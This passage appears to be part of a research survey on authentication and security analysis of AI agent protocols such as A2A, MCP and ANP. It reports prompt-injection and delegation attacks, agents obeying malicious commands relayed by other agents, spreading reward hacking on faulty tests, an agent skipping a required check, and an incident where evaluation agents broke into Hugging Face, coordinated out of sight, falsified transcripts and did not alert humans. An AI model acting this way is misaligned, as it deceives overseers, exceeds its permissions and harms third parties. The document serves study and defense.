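A proof in StrandsRocq takes more initial effort than an analysis with an automatic tool, but much of it can be reused. The agreement proof for the two-message protocol is about 60 lines, and replacing A's name with B's required changing only a couple of details in the proof. The Needham-Schroeder-Lowe proof is nearly 400 lines, compared with 1,954 in Li and Pang's version.

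Much of the work of analyzing a deployed protocol comes before anyone runs a tool. SecureDNA had no adequate written description of its protocols, so Sherman and colleagues reconstructed them from about 64,000 lines of sparsely commented code and from recorded network traffic. They also had to write precise security goals because SecureDNA's documents contained none. Their paper drew on three student projects. UAF's specification fills at least 12 long documents and states its goals only informally. The CPSA study of UAF, published in November 2025, grew out of an analysis begun by 2021. Golaszewski and colleagues chose CPSA partly because they knew the tool and had access to its experts, advantages that most companies deploying agents lack.

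A finished proof is also only as reliable as its model of the system. In 2021 Feng and colleagues analyzed UAF with ProVerif, another automatic tool, and found several attacks. But Golaszewski and colleagues noted that this analysis represented each TLS connection by a unique identifier, which amounts to a perfect channel binding. The analysis therefore could not reveal weaknesses in the imperfect bindings UAF actually offers.

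An implementation can prevent an attack that the protocol's model allows. SecureDNA's database does not tie each answer to the query it responds to. If a synthesizer reconnected within the same TLS session, an attacker on the network could replace an answer with one from the earlier connection, and a hazardous order might pass as harmless. The software currently prevents this attack by not permitting such reconnections, but a later change to the TLS settings could make it possible.

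More often, the code adds problems of its own. eBay's server verified the device's signature but never checked the signed data, so a client would have gained nothing by using channel binding. SecureDNA's software encrypted stored keys with a passphrase and then wrote the passphrase to a location the user chose, which might be an ordinary file. It also generated the keyservers' shared secret in one place, although the design called for the servers to generate it jointly. The CPSA models start with keys already in place, so they would be the same either way.

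## Formal analyses of agent protocols

SecureDNA and UAF each added their own authentication messages on top of TLS. A2A adds none, and its agents identify one another through TLS and ordinary web credentials, so a proof about A2A's own messages would establish little about who sent them.

### How A2A agents authenticate

The maintainers of A2A froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats agents as standard business applications and leaves identity to the layers underneath. Suppose the planning agent wants the payments agent to make a refund:

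1. The planning agent looks up the accepted kinds of credential in the payments agent's Agent Card. These may be OAuth tokens, API keys (fixed secret strings) or client certificates.
2. It gets such a credential by some route outside A2A.
3. It connects to the payments agent over TLS and checks the server's certificate.
4. It attaches the credential to every request it sends.
5. The payments agent checks the credential each time, then applies its own policy to decide whether to grant the request.

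The specification requires encryption in production and a credential check on every request, but only recommends that the client validate the server's certificate.

Each check covers a single connection. If the planning agent reaches the payments agent through a bookkeeping agent, the payments agent authenticates the bookkeeping agent, and A2A gives it no information about the shop. Lotfi and colleagues call this hop-by-hop authentication.

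The Agent Card is a weak point because it tells the planning agent where to send its requests. The Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to treat a fetched card as untrusted input. A false card might copy a trusted one and change only the address, or it might contain hidden instructions for the language model that reads it. Signing is optional for publishers, but clients should verify at least one signature before trusting a card. Checking a signature against a known key would expose a changed address, but not hidden instructions that the publisher wrote.

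A signed card resembles an unsolicited test, one of the authentication tests. It shows that the holder of the signing key approved the text, but not when. The client must also establish whose key it is. The signature's header may give a web address for fetching the key, and a client that accepts any key it finds there establishes only that the card's author has a key.

### Where the challenge and response are

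On a plain reading of the specification, an A2A client presents a credential and the server accepts or rejects it, so A2A's own messages contain no challenge and response to which an authentication test could apply.

If the credential is a client certificate, an authentication test would examine the TLS handshake, in which the client signs data that includes a fresh value from the server. If it is an OAuth token, the client had an earlier exchange with the server that issued it. An API key involves no challenge, so the payments agent can confirm only that the sender knows the key.

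The results that earlier analyses proved about TLS and OAuth therefore also apply to A2A, under the same assumptions. This reliance on existing standards will probably last. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Rosomakho, Campbell et al., 2026), a draft standard written partly by staff of OpenAI and Okta, proposes applying existing standards to agents instead of defining new protocols.

A sound protocol can still be unsuitable for the setting in which it is used, and Sherman and colleagues point out that formal analysis does not detect this. For example, TLS authenticates the two ends of one connection, but a refund request may pass through several before it reaches the payments agent.

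A search on 6 December 2026 of preprints posted since the start of 2025 found no strand-space or CPSA analysis of A2A, MCP or the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), a third standard, which gives agents verifiable identities. The search did not cover work published elsewhere, so such an analysis may exist. Two research groups have formally analyzed agent protocols with other tools, mostly examining what happens after authentication succeeds.

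### A2ABreak and the compliant adversary

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) compares A2A, MCP and two other protocols, but Lotfi and colleagues note that it relies on a literature review. Their own system, A2ABreak, works from the text of the A2A 1.0 specification.

Their authenticated adversary may be a client, a server or an agent in the middle of a chain. Every participant, including the adversary, follows all requirements and recommendations and enables every optional safeguard, such as card signing. A finding counts as a vulnerability only if a possible sequence of steps violates a security goal stated in the specification and a mechanism that would have prevented the violation is missing.

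A2ABreak first turns the specification into a finite-state machine, which lists the states an interaction can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Language models read the specification once for definitions and once for rules, and produced 929 formal statements. Only 283 described a state or a change of state. The system used these to build a machine with 38 states and 245 transitions, then merged duplicates to leave 37 states and 76 transitions. People checked the results between stages. One complete run cost about $41 in model usage.

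Lotfi and colleagues tested this extraction on 14 older protocols whose state machines are known. On average across the protocols, it recovered 70% of the known transitions, but only 32% of the transitions it produced matched a known one. They attribute the low match rate to the reference diagrams, which leave out behavior that the specifications define. A missing transition in an extracted machine could hide an attack, and a false one could suggest an attack that isn't there.

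The search for vulnerabilities ran five times and produced 17 candidates. An automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, set aside one duplicate, and rejected four because an existing rule prevented the attack. Excluding the duplicate, precision was 11 out of 15, or 73.3%.

The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real flaws that a method finds. With a precision of 73.3%, that score requires a recall of 100%. However, the reviewers judged only the candidate flaws that A2ABreak proposed, so the score doesn't measure how many real flaws it missed.

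The state machine seemed to help. Given only the specification, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed nine attacks in two runs, and all nine failed the same checks, mostly because the specification already prohibited them.

### Three missing guarantees

Lotfi and colleagues describe three of the eleven vulnerabilities in detail. In each case, authentication can work correctly while another property fails.

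| Subject | Property that fails | What authentication still establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Context ownership | Only the client that started a conversation, or one it has admitted, can act in it | Which client sent each message |
| Identity across delegation | An agent at the end of a chain can tell who first made the request | Which agent passed it on last |
| Skill claims | An agent that advertises a skill has that skill | Which agent published the claim, if it signed its card |

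A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, and an agent can draw on a context's history when it answers. Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A ties each task to the client that created it but has no such rule for contexts. If two shops use the same payments agent, the agent could correctly identify which shop sent each message and still let one shop's messages affect how it handles the other's refunds.

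The specification requires an authorization check on every request and requires agents to limit access to "tasks and other resources", which could include contexts. But it also lets each agent define who may access what, so an agent whose policy ignores the ownership of contexts could arguably comply.

The second property fails because authentication between neighboring agents does not authenticate the whole chain. If the planning agent delegates to the bookkeeping agent, which delegates to the payments agent, each neighboring pair may reach injective agreement even if the shop never asked for the refund. A2A does not require an agent to receive a matching request before sending one, so the payments agent cannot reason back through the chain as A could through the server in Otway-Rees.

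This matters most when an agent needs extra permission partway through a task. The agent can pause and ask its client. If the client is another agent, it can pass the question to its own client, and so on until the question reaches someone who can decide. Each agent in the chain writes its own explanation of what it needs. Lotfi and colleagues object that nothing in the protocol identifies the agent that first asked, so the person who decides may think the request came from the agent that passed it to them.

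The specification offers some protection by recommending that a credential go directly to the agent that needs it, outside the chain, and that a credential sent through the chain work only for that agent. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the second recommendation is unenforceable if A2A never identifies that agent. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that develops identity tools for agents, adds that the specification does not define what the permission covers or how long it lasts.

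An agent's publisher describes the agent's skills in plain text in its Agent Card. A signature shows who published the description but not whether it is accurate. In the notation of trust management, the client learns that $P$ says $\phi$ but needs some other reason to believe $\phi$.

Lotfi and colleagues checked these three findings with established formal tools. For contexts and skills they used Alloy, which searches small structures for a case that breaks a stated rule. For delegation they used TLA+, a language for describing a system as states and permitted steps, and its checker TLC. Each model included A2A's existing protections and still produced a violation, which disappeared when the researchers added the missing mechanism. The other eight findings rest on the automated checks and the manual review. The researchers reported the context and delegation problems to A2A's maintainers,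 who are working with them on changes to the specification.

### Is the obstacle the attacker or the property?

Lotfi and colleagues say they did not use ProVerif or similar tools because such tools assume an attacker on the network, whereas their own adversary is a compliant participant. This explanation is incomplete because the Dolev-Yao attacker is also a legitimate user and can do everything the compliant adversary can do. A Dolev-Yao analysis of the same property under the same rules would therefore find a violation whenever the compliant adversary can cause one. It might also find violations that require control of the network, but an analyst could rule most of those out by modelling each TLS connection as a secure channel.

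Syverson and colleagues' theorem does not show that the compliant adversary is as dangerous as the Dolev-Yao attacker. The dishonest participant in the theorem has to respect only the format of messages, whereas the compliant adversary obeys every rule.

The first two properties are similar to those that Dolev-Yao tools check, because they have the same form as agreement: if one event happens, another must have happened earlier. One requires that, if the payments agent answers a client in some context, that client created the context or its creator admitted the client. The other requires that, if the payments agent acts on the shop's behalf, the shop asked it to.

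A2A contexts are awkward to model in strand spaces because a context is a record that one strand writes and another reads, and strand spaces have no such shared memory. TLA+ represents shared memory directly, which is a practical reason to choose it whatever the attacker model.

Verifying that an agent has the skill it advertises is harder, because the skill is a fact about the agent and not about messages. Switching to another verification tool does not help. Lotfi and colleagues propose a repair in which a trusted third party vouches for the skill. A formal model can check that the client asked for the third party's statement, but not that the statement is true.

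The choice of attacker does matter for two of the other findings, which concern tasks that never finish. In one, agents delegate to each other in a circle, and in the other, a paused task has no time limit. A Dolev-Yao attacker can block every message, so no protocol can guarantee progress against one. Under that assumption, A2A would be indistinguishable from a protocol with sensible time limits.

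Using a weak adversary makes the attacks more convincing, since they work even if everybody follows the rules. But it makes the repairs less convincing, since a repair that stops a compliant participant may not stop one who breaks the rules.

### AgentThread and its predecessor

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Dolev-Yao attacker and also uses TLA+. Its system, AgentThread, also lets the attacker plant instructions in web pages, tool outputs or other agents' messages, forge or inflate an agent's list of capabilities, and gain authority by passing it through a chain of delegations.

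In a standard strand space, the attacker can send any text, but the text doesn't affect what an honest participant does next. AgentThread lets the attacker plant instructions that can steer an agent's later actions, as happens when an agent is hijacked. The models represent an injection's effect on the protocol but not how the language model works, so they show what a successful injection could lead to but not how often injections succeed.

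AgentThread extracts rules from a protocol's documents, with people and automatic checks controlling the quality, and translates them into TLA+. The model checker TLC then searches for the shortest sequence of steps that violates each security property. Where possible, AgentThread replays the sequence against the protocol's software libraries. The study covers MCP, A2A, ANP, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents.

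The system appears to be a later version of one that *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) presented in March. The two papers share their first two authors, basic method and a set of eleven security checks, and *AgentRFC* promised a complete version.

| | *AgentRFC*, March 2026 | AgentThread, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification-level findings | 33 | 35 |
| Implementation tests | 42 | 80 |
| Models that combine two protocols or servers | 5 | 8 |
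| Properties violated in those models | 20 of 21 | 30 of 43 |

The newer set of 43 includes twelve checks of whether the software connecting two protocols stays within its stated rights. Zheng and colleagues describe these twelve as positive controls, so the last row does not show that the protocols improved.

The papers also differ about ANP. Zheng and Zhang call it the "Agent Negotiation Protocol" and rate its specification the least mature of the five. Zheng and colleagues studied the Agent Network Protocol and found it had the strongest built-in security mechanisms. Zheng and Zhang's March results may therefore concern a different document, so only the June results can safely be applied to ANP.

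### What the 35 findings mean

AgentThread considered 11 checks for each of five protocols, or 55 combinations. It found a problem in 35 and none in 10, and did not apply the check in the other 10. Implementation tests confirmed 12 of the 35 findings, and the other 23 are based only on the specifications and models.

The total includes very different kinds of failures. MCP's specification requires servers to sanitize tool output, but in the tests, five injected instructions passed through MCP's library unchanged. Zheng and colleagues count this as a breach of the standard. They also found that MCP can close a session without revoking the session's credential. They count this as a weaker kind of gap because it can happen without an attacker and MCP only recommends limits on how long tokens last.

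A2A's four confirmed failures concern limits on delegation, user consent, audit records and credential revocation. The researchers found no requirement for any of these in A2A, so each failure is a gap measured against their own list of what an agent protocol should provide.

The delegation check is simple to state. Following Zheng and Zhang, let $\mathrm{caps}_0(A)$ be the set of capabilities that agent $A$ originally had, and $\mathrm{delegation}[A][B]$ the set it passes to $B$. For all different agents $A$ and $B$, the check requires

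$$\mathrm{delegation}[A][B] \subseteq \mathrm{caps}_0(A)$$

TLC found a run of A2A in which an agent receives a capability and an attacker then passes on more than the agent was granted. The researchers had given the attacker this power from the start, and the result shows that no rule in A2A prevents its use. This is useful to know, but less surprising than an attack that combines permitted steps in an unexpected order.

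A2A passed AgentThread's checks on identity and "capability attestation", while A2ABreak found that A2A's skill claims are unattested. The two papers use "attestation" for different things. AgentThread defines it as a cryptographic link between a list of capabilities and the agent that declares it, which a signed Agent Card can provide. For A2ABreak, attestation requires evidence that the agent has the capabilities it declares.

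TLC explored small models, with at most 12 operations, depending on the model, and a handful of agents, sessions or messages. A violation found within these limits is a real violation in the model, but a property that holds for 12 operations could fail at the thirteenth. A finished CPSA search, by comparison, covers any number of sessions. Zheng and colleagues say their results are neither proofs for unbounded systems nor estimates of how common the problems are. Their A2A tests used version 0.3.25 of the software library, not version 1.0.

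### When agents combine protocols

Many agents use several protocols or servers at once, and text passes between them through the agent's language model. Zheng and colleagues begin with a case from the security company Snyk, in which an agent uses one MCP server to fetch a web page and another to read files. Hidden text on the page leads the agent to read a private file and send its contents out through the first server. Every message is valid, and both servers carry out the agent's requests.

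Guttman and Thayer Fábrega's disjoint encryption condition would not prevent this, because the agent itself reads the text in one protocol and acts on it in the other.

AgentThread tested eight combinations, each of two protocols or two servers, against 43 security properties and found violations of 30. In the model that joins MCP to A2A, text planted in a tool's output reaches the software connecting the two protocols, which then causes an A2A agent to receive more authority than it was originally granted. Neither protocol keeps a complete record of what happened, because the connecting software is outside both.

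The two combinations that involve ANP bear most directly on authentication. ANP agents have decentralized identifiers, which let others verify an agent's identity cryptographically, and ANP passed the check on identity. In fact, ANP's identity check was the only security-relevant control in the study that a specification assigned to somebody and the software also enforced. (The other enforced controls concerned message formats and the handling of sessions.)

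ANP still failed three of four properties when combined with MCP, and three of four when combined with A2A. Zheng and colleagues conclude that verifying an agent's identity doesn't limit the content it passes on or the authority it delegates. A payments agent could correctly verify the planning agent's identity and still act on an instruction that came from a customer's web page, or accept authority that the shop never gave.

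This conclusion is close to what the definition of authentication suggests, since an identity check does not cover content. The models add a check that no other rule in the combined protocols fills this gap. However, they are the least tested part of the study. TLC explored only eight operations in each model, and the researchers did not replay the violations on running software.

Someone would also need to be responsible for fixing such failures. Zheng and colleagues examined who is responsible for each security control in four of the protocols and found 32 gaps. In 18 of these, the specification assigns the duty to someone, but the software library provides no way to carry it out. No protocol assigns responsibility for the software that connects it to another protocol, so a researcher who finds a flaw there may have nobody to report it to.

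## Experiments and incidents with AI agents as participants

The proofs and models described so far assume that an honest participant follows its role exactly. Ordinary software does this unless it has a bug. A language model chooses each step based on everything it has read, including text from other agents, so only observation can show whether it follows its role.

Controlled experiments can show what causes a behavior, but only in situations that researchers designed. Incident reports and measurements of deployed systems show what has happened in practice, but they rarely show why it happened or how likely it is to happen elsewhere.

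### Language models that run the protocol themselves

Agents that use A2A or MCP normally leave authentication to ordinary software. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the Technical University of Berlin in which language models were given written instructions for mutual authentication and ran the procedure themselves.

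Each agent had a decentralized identifier, a self-issued name whose public key others could look up on a shared ledger. It also held credentials containing claims about it signed by another party. To authenticate each other, two agents each had to prove that they held the private key for their own identifier and show credentials tied to that identifier. Separate software tools made and checked the signatures, because language models cannot do this themselves. The models decided what to send, when to use a tool and when to move on.

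The researchers tested three processes. In the first two, a new agent and an issuing agent within one organization's domain authenticated each other, and the issuing agent then gave the new one a more detailed credential. One of these processes used the agent framework LangChain and the other used AutoGen. In the third, agents from different domains authenticated each other over A2A. With each of four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their "mini" versions), the researchers ran the LangChain and AutoGen processes 100 times each and the A2A process 10 times.

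With GPT-4.1, agents completed the AutoGen and A2A processes in nearly every run, but their completion rate with LangChain was low, although the instructions were largely the same. Some agents forgot data they had already obtained and asked for it again. Others authenticated successfully and then waited indefinitely instead of requesting the credential. The two sides sometimes disagreed about which step they had reached. Models also altered credentials while passing them along, omitting required fields or misspelling attributes, which made the signatures invalid.

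Most of these failures do not weaken authentication, because the strand model allows a participant to stop after any step and an altered credential fails the signature check. A payments agent with these faults would reject genuine requests but would not pay impostors.

In a more serious run, an agent failed to authenticate, and both agents agreed that one-way authentication was enough to issue the credential, which was against their instructions. On a plain reading of the definitions, the issuing agent's strand was no longer regular, although nobody had stolen its key. The conclusion of a proof that relied on an honest issuer completing both checks would be false for this run, even if the attacker held no keys. This happened once in at least 800 runs that could have ended with a new credential. No attacker was trying to cause it, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a persistent attacker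 could talk an agent out of a check.

The researchers had left the procedure to the models partly for flexibility. A model can interpret claims written in ordinary language and adapt the procedure to the situation, for example by reducing it to one-way authentication where appropriate. After the tests, they questioned whether this design was practical. They also warned that their results depend strongly on their implementation and don't show that the approach is fundamentally impractical. Much more capable models released since then would probably complete more runs.

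Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move credential handling into fixed code. The model would still decide when to start a conversation, whether to share a credential and how to interpret a partner's claims. An analyst could then treat the sequence of messages as the output of ordinary software, but not the decisions that depend on it.

### Requests from other agents

An agent that has correctly authenticated its partner still has to decide whether to act on the partner's requests. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request from one source will accept it from another agent. They asked 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to run malicious software on their own machines. The request came directly from a user, from hidden text in a document, or from a second agent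 that had read such a document.

Of the 18 models, 17 carried out the user's request, 15 obeyed the document, and all 18 obeyed the other agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted only the document, while Llama 4 resisted both the document and the user.

For these figures, Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if it complied at least once across six wordings, with up to three attempts at each. The figures are not success rates, because a model that complied once in 18 attempts counts the same as one that always complied. The agents also had only minimal instructions about security, because the study was meant to test the models' built-in resistance.

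Lupinacci and colleagues attributed the difference to the models' trust in other agents, but their design allows another explanation. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out what the other agent sent. The command also arrived without the text that surrounded it in the other tests, so it might have looked less suspicious. An agent with the same job might have obeyed a user just as readily.

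*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tests more directly whether the source matters, although it concerns wrong answers and not harmful requests. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly on its own and showed the model a draft with a wrong answer. They changed only the draft's label. The table gives the share of questions the model then answered wrongly.

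| Model | No draft | Draft from "a teammate" | Draft from "an unverified tool" | Draft without a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.6% | 26.6% | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.6% | 15.6% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 8.6% |

Each figure comes from only 64 or 70 questions, so the test could have missed small differences. But the label clearly mattered much less than the presence of the draft. Telling the models that the evidence took precedence over a teammate's draft also made little difference. If requests work the same way, the danger comes mostly from reading the message, and authenticating its sender would not cause or fix the problem.

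A label may matter more when it implies rank. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents that were asked by another agent for things a model ought to refuse were more likely to comply when the requester had the higher status. Some requests were mild, such as one for a dirty joke, and a language model judged the answers. Still, the result suggests that a payments agent might examine a request less carefully if told that it comes from an authenticated superior.

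Agents may also know who is asking and fail to act on it. A case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested whether agents would follow instructions from people who were not their owners. The agents complied with most requests, and in one case disclosed 124 email records. They showed some awareness of whom they were supposed to serve, but refused only requests that looked openly suspicious, such as one to transfer their configuration files. They seem to have judged requests by how harmful they looked rather than by who was allowed to make them, and better authentication would not have changed that.

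### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can be honest when it authenticates and behave differently an hour later. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study one way this can happen. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each before running it.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so that no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which usually showed whether each submission had been accepted or rejected. These are the main results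 for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone that received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it.

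Vaid suggests that agents may copy the method because they treat acceptance as permission, and because the record shows them that it works. Both explanations have some support. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Acceptance therefore mattered, but most agents still used the method after learning that it was not allowed.

To test how far cheating would spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. In a separate team experiment, 82%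 of agents cheated despite a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

The effect depends heavily on the model. When agents could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the models' ranking may depend on the setting. About 80% of the agents in Vaid's experiments ran GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and tested only programming tasks.

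An agent can start cheating without any change to the identity that authentication verifies. The agents that cheated after reading the record had the same model weights and the same rule against cheating as those that did not. Suppose the planning agent reads a record of invented returns that the shop's system accepted, and starts inventing returns itself. The payments agent could authenticate it before and after, with a fresh nonce each time, and correctly identify it both times. It is unknown whether cheating at programming tests carries over to false refund claims.

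The change may not last. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Starting an agent afresh might therefore undo a change that authenticating it again would not detect.

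### Authentication on deployed MCP servers

Many deployed systems do not authenticate agents. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find candidate servers, then sent each one MCP's opening message and identified 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% used fixed tokens or API keys.

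The first figure probably overstates the danger, because most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations and did not seem to hold sensitive data. But one server, which its owner had meant for internal use, gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 internal business records, including customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. MCP's history may explain some of the uneven practice. The first version, released in November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. The OAuth rules arrived in March 2025 and have changed several times since.

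Zhou and colleagues then examined 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and confirmed 325 flaws, with at least one on every server. In OAuth, the user approves a client's request in a browser, and the client receives a one-time code and exchanges it for an access token. MCP has so many clients that servers often let new ones register automatically. Of the 119 servers, 96.6% had flaws in this registration step. Some would accept an unknown client with any return address, so a user who approved a misleading request could send the code to an attacker.

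Other flaws on the researchers' list correspond closely to properties that protocol proofs check. A server that accepts a one-time code twice resembles a protocol without injective agreement, since two logins then match one approval. Another flaw is not requiring PKCE, an OAuth safeguard that works much like a challenge and response. The client includes in its request a value computed from a fresh secret, and must reveal the secret to redeem the code. This shows that whoever redeems the code also made the request.

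The 119 servers are not a random sample. Zhou and colleagues began with 1,118 servers that advertised automatic registration but could not test many of them, including 316 with strict corporate access controls, so the best-protected servers may be missing. The researchers also assumed that the MCP servers were uncompromised and looked only for ways an outsider could get in. But an outsider who obtains a token through one of these flaws holds a valid credential, which makes them the simplest kind of insider.

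A valid credential may also allow an agent to do far more than its task requires. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found that the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen do nothing by default to confine a hijacked agent, and that MCP's authorization rules confine one only partly. They tested only LangGraph; for the others, they inspected code or read the specification. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product that addresses this problem.

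### OpenAI's evaluation agents in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents behaved. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

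The agents were insiders from the start, because OpenAI had launched them, given them tasks and let them install software from a shared package store. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them used the store as a message board, and about 700 of these later took part in the attack. Each agent's task was to break into a test program through a specified flaw. This was impossible for some programs, and the agents assigned to them began to look for ways to get a passing score anyway. Many hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the scoring worked.

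METR found that agents often recognized the attack as outside their task, but ethical doubts rarely limited what they did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the copying in Vaid's experiments, but the incident had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many agents would have joined without the others' example. Some agents had also received assignments from other agents and may have taken them as instructions. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so their conduct may not be typical of agents in commercial use.

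None of the agents alerted a human. METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. A company therefore can't assume that its honest agents will report a dishonest one.

The agents created their own authentication scheme. Anyone could post to the board under any name, and on 13 July one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Another agent then published a public key alongside its name and started signing its messages. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. They used signatures particularly for orders to proceed or wait.

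In authentication-test terms, each signed message was an unsolicited test, like a signed Agent Card. The signature showed that the key's holder had approved the text, but not which agent that was, because nothing linked names to agents before the first claim on the board. As METR describes the scheme, readers also issued no challenge, so someone could have reposted an old order. Some agents checked signatures carefully, but at least one acted on a signed message without verifying it. Where the scheme worked, it helped the agents coordinate an unauthorized operation.

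OpenAI did not immediately realize that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer whose data might be affected. On 19 July an internal tool alerted OpenAI to unusual identity-related activity, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. The agents had used other people's credentials that they had found exposed online. Checking such a credential identifies the account it belongs to, but not which agent is using it or who is responsible for that agent.

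Some of these agents had tampered with the records that an investigator would normally use to find out what they did. They wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified entries. At first the agents could only add invented output to a command's real output, but later techniques let them replace the output or run a different command from the one shown. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to recognize. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on AI agents to read most of them, and it could not rule out that the reviewing agents had missed subtler changes.

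## Designs that add evidence about an agent's code, authority or claims

When a payments agent authenticates the planning agent, it establishes who sent the refund request. It may also need evidence of what software produced the request, who authorized it and whether its statements are true. Several recent designs supply such evidence. Each requires the payments agent to trust something other than the planning agent, such as a registry, a processor or a log.

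### Attestation between agents

The code of ordinary software determines how it responds to a message. If the payments agent could verify which program its partner was running, and someone had examined that program, the payments agent would have grounds for treating its partner's strand as regular. Attestation is evidence about which program is running, signed by a component that the attested agent does not control.

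*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an identity system that can work alongside A2A or MCP. A central registry issues each agent an identity card:

$$\mathrm{card} = \mathrm{Sign}_{\mathrm{registry}}(\mathrm{ID} \parallel K_{\mathrm{pub}} \parallel S_{\max})$$

Here $\mathrm{ID}$ is the agent's identifier, $K_{\mathrm{pub}}$ is its public key and $S_{\max}$ is the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use. Before signing, the registry checks the developer's signing key, a hash of the agent's code and the login of the person deploying it, and records where the agent will run. So someone who steals only that person's login can't register different code in the developer's name.

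A kernel, a separate component that signs on the agent's behalf, holds the agent's private key. The language model can request a signature but never receives the key. Depending on the deployment, the kernel keeps the key in a protected file, in the operating system's key store or in a hardware enclave.

When the planning agent A contacts the payments agent B, their kernels carry out what Zou and colleagues call mutual attestation:

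1. A's kernel looks up both cards and checks the registry's signature, the expiry date and whether anyone has revoked them.
2. It generates a nonce $n_A$, valid for 60 seconds, signs it and sends the nonce and signature to B's kernel.
3. B's kernel checks the signature against A's card. It then generates its own nonce $n_B$, signs it and sends both back.
4. A's kernel checks B's signature against B's card.
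5. The session gets only the permissions that appear on both cards, and B's own policy can reduce them further.
6. Both kernels hash the two nonces and two signatures into a shared secret and issue short-lived session tokens.

The registry checked the code hash when it issued the card, but the kernels do not measure the running code during this exchange. The signature is therefore linked to the code only if the kernel does not sign for any other program.

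The exchange also differs from the patterns that authentication tests cover. In an incoming test, B would sign a value that A had just chosen, but here each kernel signs only its own nonce. On a plain reading of the theorems, A's kernel gets an unsolicited test, which doesn't show that B's signature is recent. The signed value also doesn't include the time or the partner's name. All four values that make up the shared secret cross the network, so its secrecy seems to depend on TLS or some other underlying encryption.

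Zou and colleagues argue for their security properties in prose and leave detailed proofs and measurements to later papers. Their attacker controls the network and can also take over an agent's application logic, for example through prompt injection. They assume an honest registry and an uncompromised kernel, and they exclude attacks in which a hijacked agent misuses permissions it legitimately has.

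### Using the program as the identity

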